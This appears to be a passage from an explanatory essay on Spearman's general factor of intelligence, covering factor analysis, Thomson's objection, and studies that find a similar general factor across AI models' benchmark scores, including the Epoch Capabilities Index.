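People can also resemble one another in the way their abilities go together. Spearman's general ability, *g*, is not something a psychologist measures directly. It comes from a calculation called factor analysis, which starts from the correlations between tests. Here is an invented example:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic** | 0.72 | | |
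| **Puzzles** | 0.63 | 0.56 | |
| **Memory** | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Suppose each person's score on test $i$ is $\lambda_i g$ plus a part that is specific to that test. The number $\lambda_i$ is the test's loading on the general factor. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests must be

$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

Four loadings (0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5) reproduce all six correlations in the table. Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variation that the factor explains, which averages 55% across the four tests.

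Real correlations never fit this well, and most psychologists add narrower factors. For example, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes the usual distinction between fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill already learned.

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that such a pattern could arise without a single underlying ability. If each test of the imaginary brain uses 200 of its 500 tricks, picked at random, any two tests will share about 80 tricks. If skill at one trick is also unrelated to skill at another, scores on the two tests will have a correlation of about $80/200 = 0.4$. Factor analysis will then find a general factor with a loading of 0.63 on every test, because $0.63^2$ is about 0.4, even though this brain has no general ability.

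Even when tests use different numbers of tricks, we can't tell from their correlations whether there is one ability or 500. If two tests use shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the tricks, their expected correlation is $\sqrt{p_i}\sqrt{p_j}$, which is again a product of two loadings. The correlations therefore fit both a simple theory of intelligence and the view that no simple theory exists. Oldenburg and colleagues note that the long dispute over whether *g* is a real capacity or a useful statistic mirrors their division between realists and pluralists.

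### The general factor in AI models

Researchers have repeated the analysis with AI models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. An early study of 29 language models found several related factors, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The largest, comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size. Ilić and Gignac later studied 591 models and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variation.

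More recent figures are higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single dimension explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, though that is too few models and tests to establish much.

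The Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, relies on the same regularity. It gives each model $m$ one capability number $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $\alpha_b$, and assumes that the model's score is about

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

With a steepness of 1, a model whose capability is 2 above the difficulty scores 88%, and one that is 2 below scores 12%. The formula lets Epoch AI compare models that never took the same tests. But it assumes a single dimension, so the index can't be evidence that one is enough. In 2025, Epoch AI looked for further dimensions in its benchmark data and found a smaller second one. Models at one end of it, many of them versions of Claude, were relatively good at using tools to carry out tasks and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

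Thomson's objection applies to AI models too, because nearly every benchmark requires a model to read a question and follow instructions. A simpler rival explanation is that abilities rise together as models develop, just as shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary among children of all ages because both increase as children grow up. Models in these studies come from different years and differ enormously in size. Developers have added computing power, data and practice on every popular skill at the same time, so even completely separate abilities would have improved together.

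Researchers could settle this with AI in a way that psychologists can't with people. They could take several copies of one model, train each on a single skill, and measure whether its other skills improve. If training on chess also improved medical diagnosis and programming, those skills would have to share something general. If each copy improved only at the skill it was trained on, the general factor would mostly reflect how companies train their models.

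### Uneven performance

People who use AI models often notice how uneven they are, which is compatible with a strong general factor for two reasons. First, a factor that explains 75% of the variance in a test's scores leaves 25% unexplained. Spread is the square root of variance, so the scores of equally capable models on that test will be about half as spread out as the scores of all models. Second, correlations don't depend on average scores. If every model scored 30 points lower on one benchmark, the correlations would be the same, so factor analysis can't detect a weakness that all models share.

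The best frontier model initially scored below 1% on the games of ARC-AGI-3 in the same year that AI found a faster algorithm for 3-SAT. By December, the best score in the standard setup had risen to 81.2%.

Sceptics about a simple theory can answer that the weakness disappeared so quickly because developers worked on it directly, and that the next unfamiliar test will expose another. That pattern would fit either a collection of separate skills or a general learner that had not yet seen the right data. How quickly models master tasks nobody prepared them for is therefore more informative than their scores on familiar ones.

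The word "uneven" also takes the human profile as the standard. People multiply long numbers badly and recognise faces easily, while a pocket calculator multiplies well but can't recognise faces. If the human mind is one of many possible kinds, we should expect other minds to have different strengths and weaknesses, whichever picture is right. A short theory would have to predict some of these differences.
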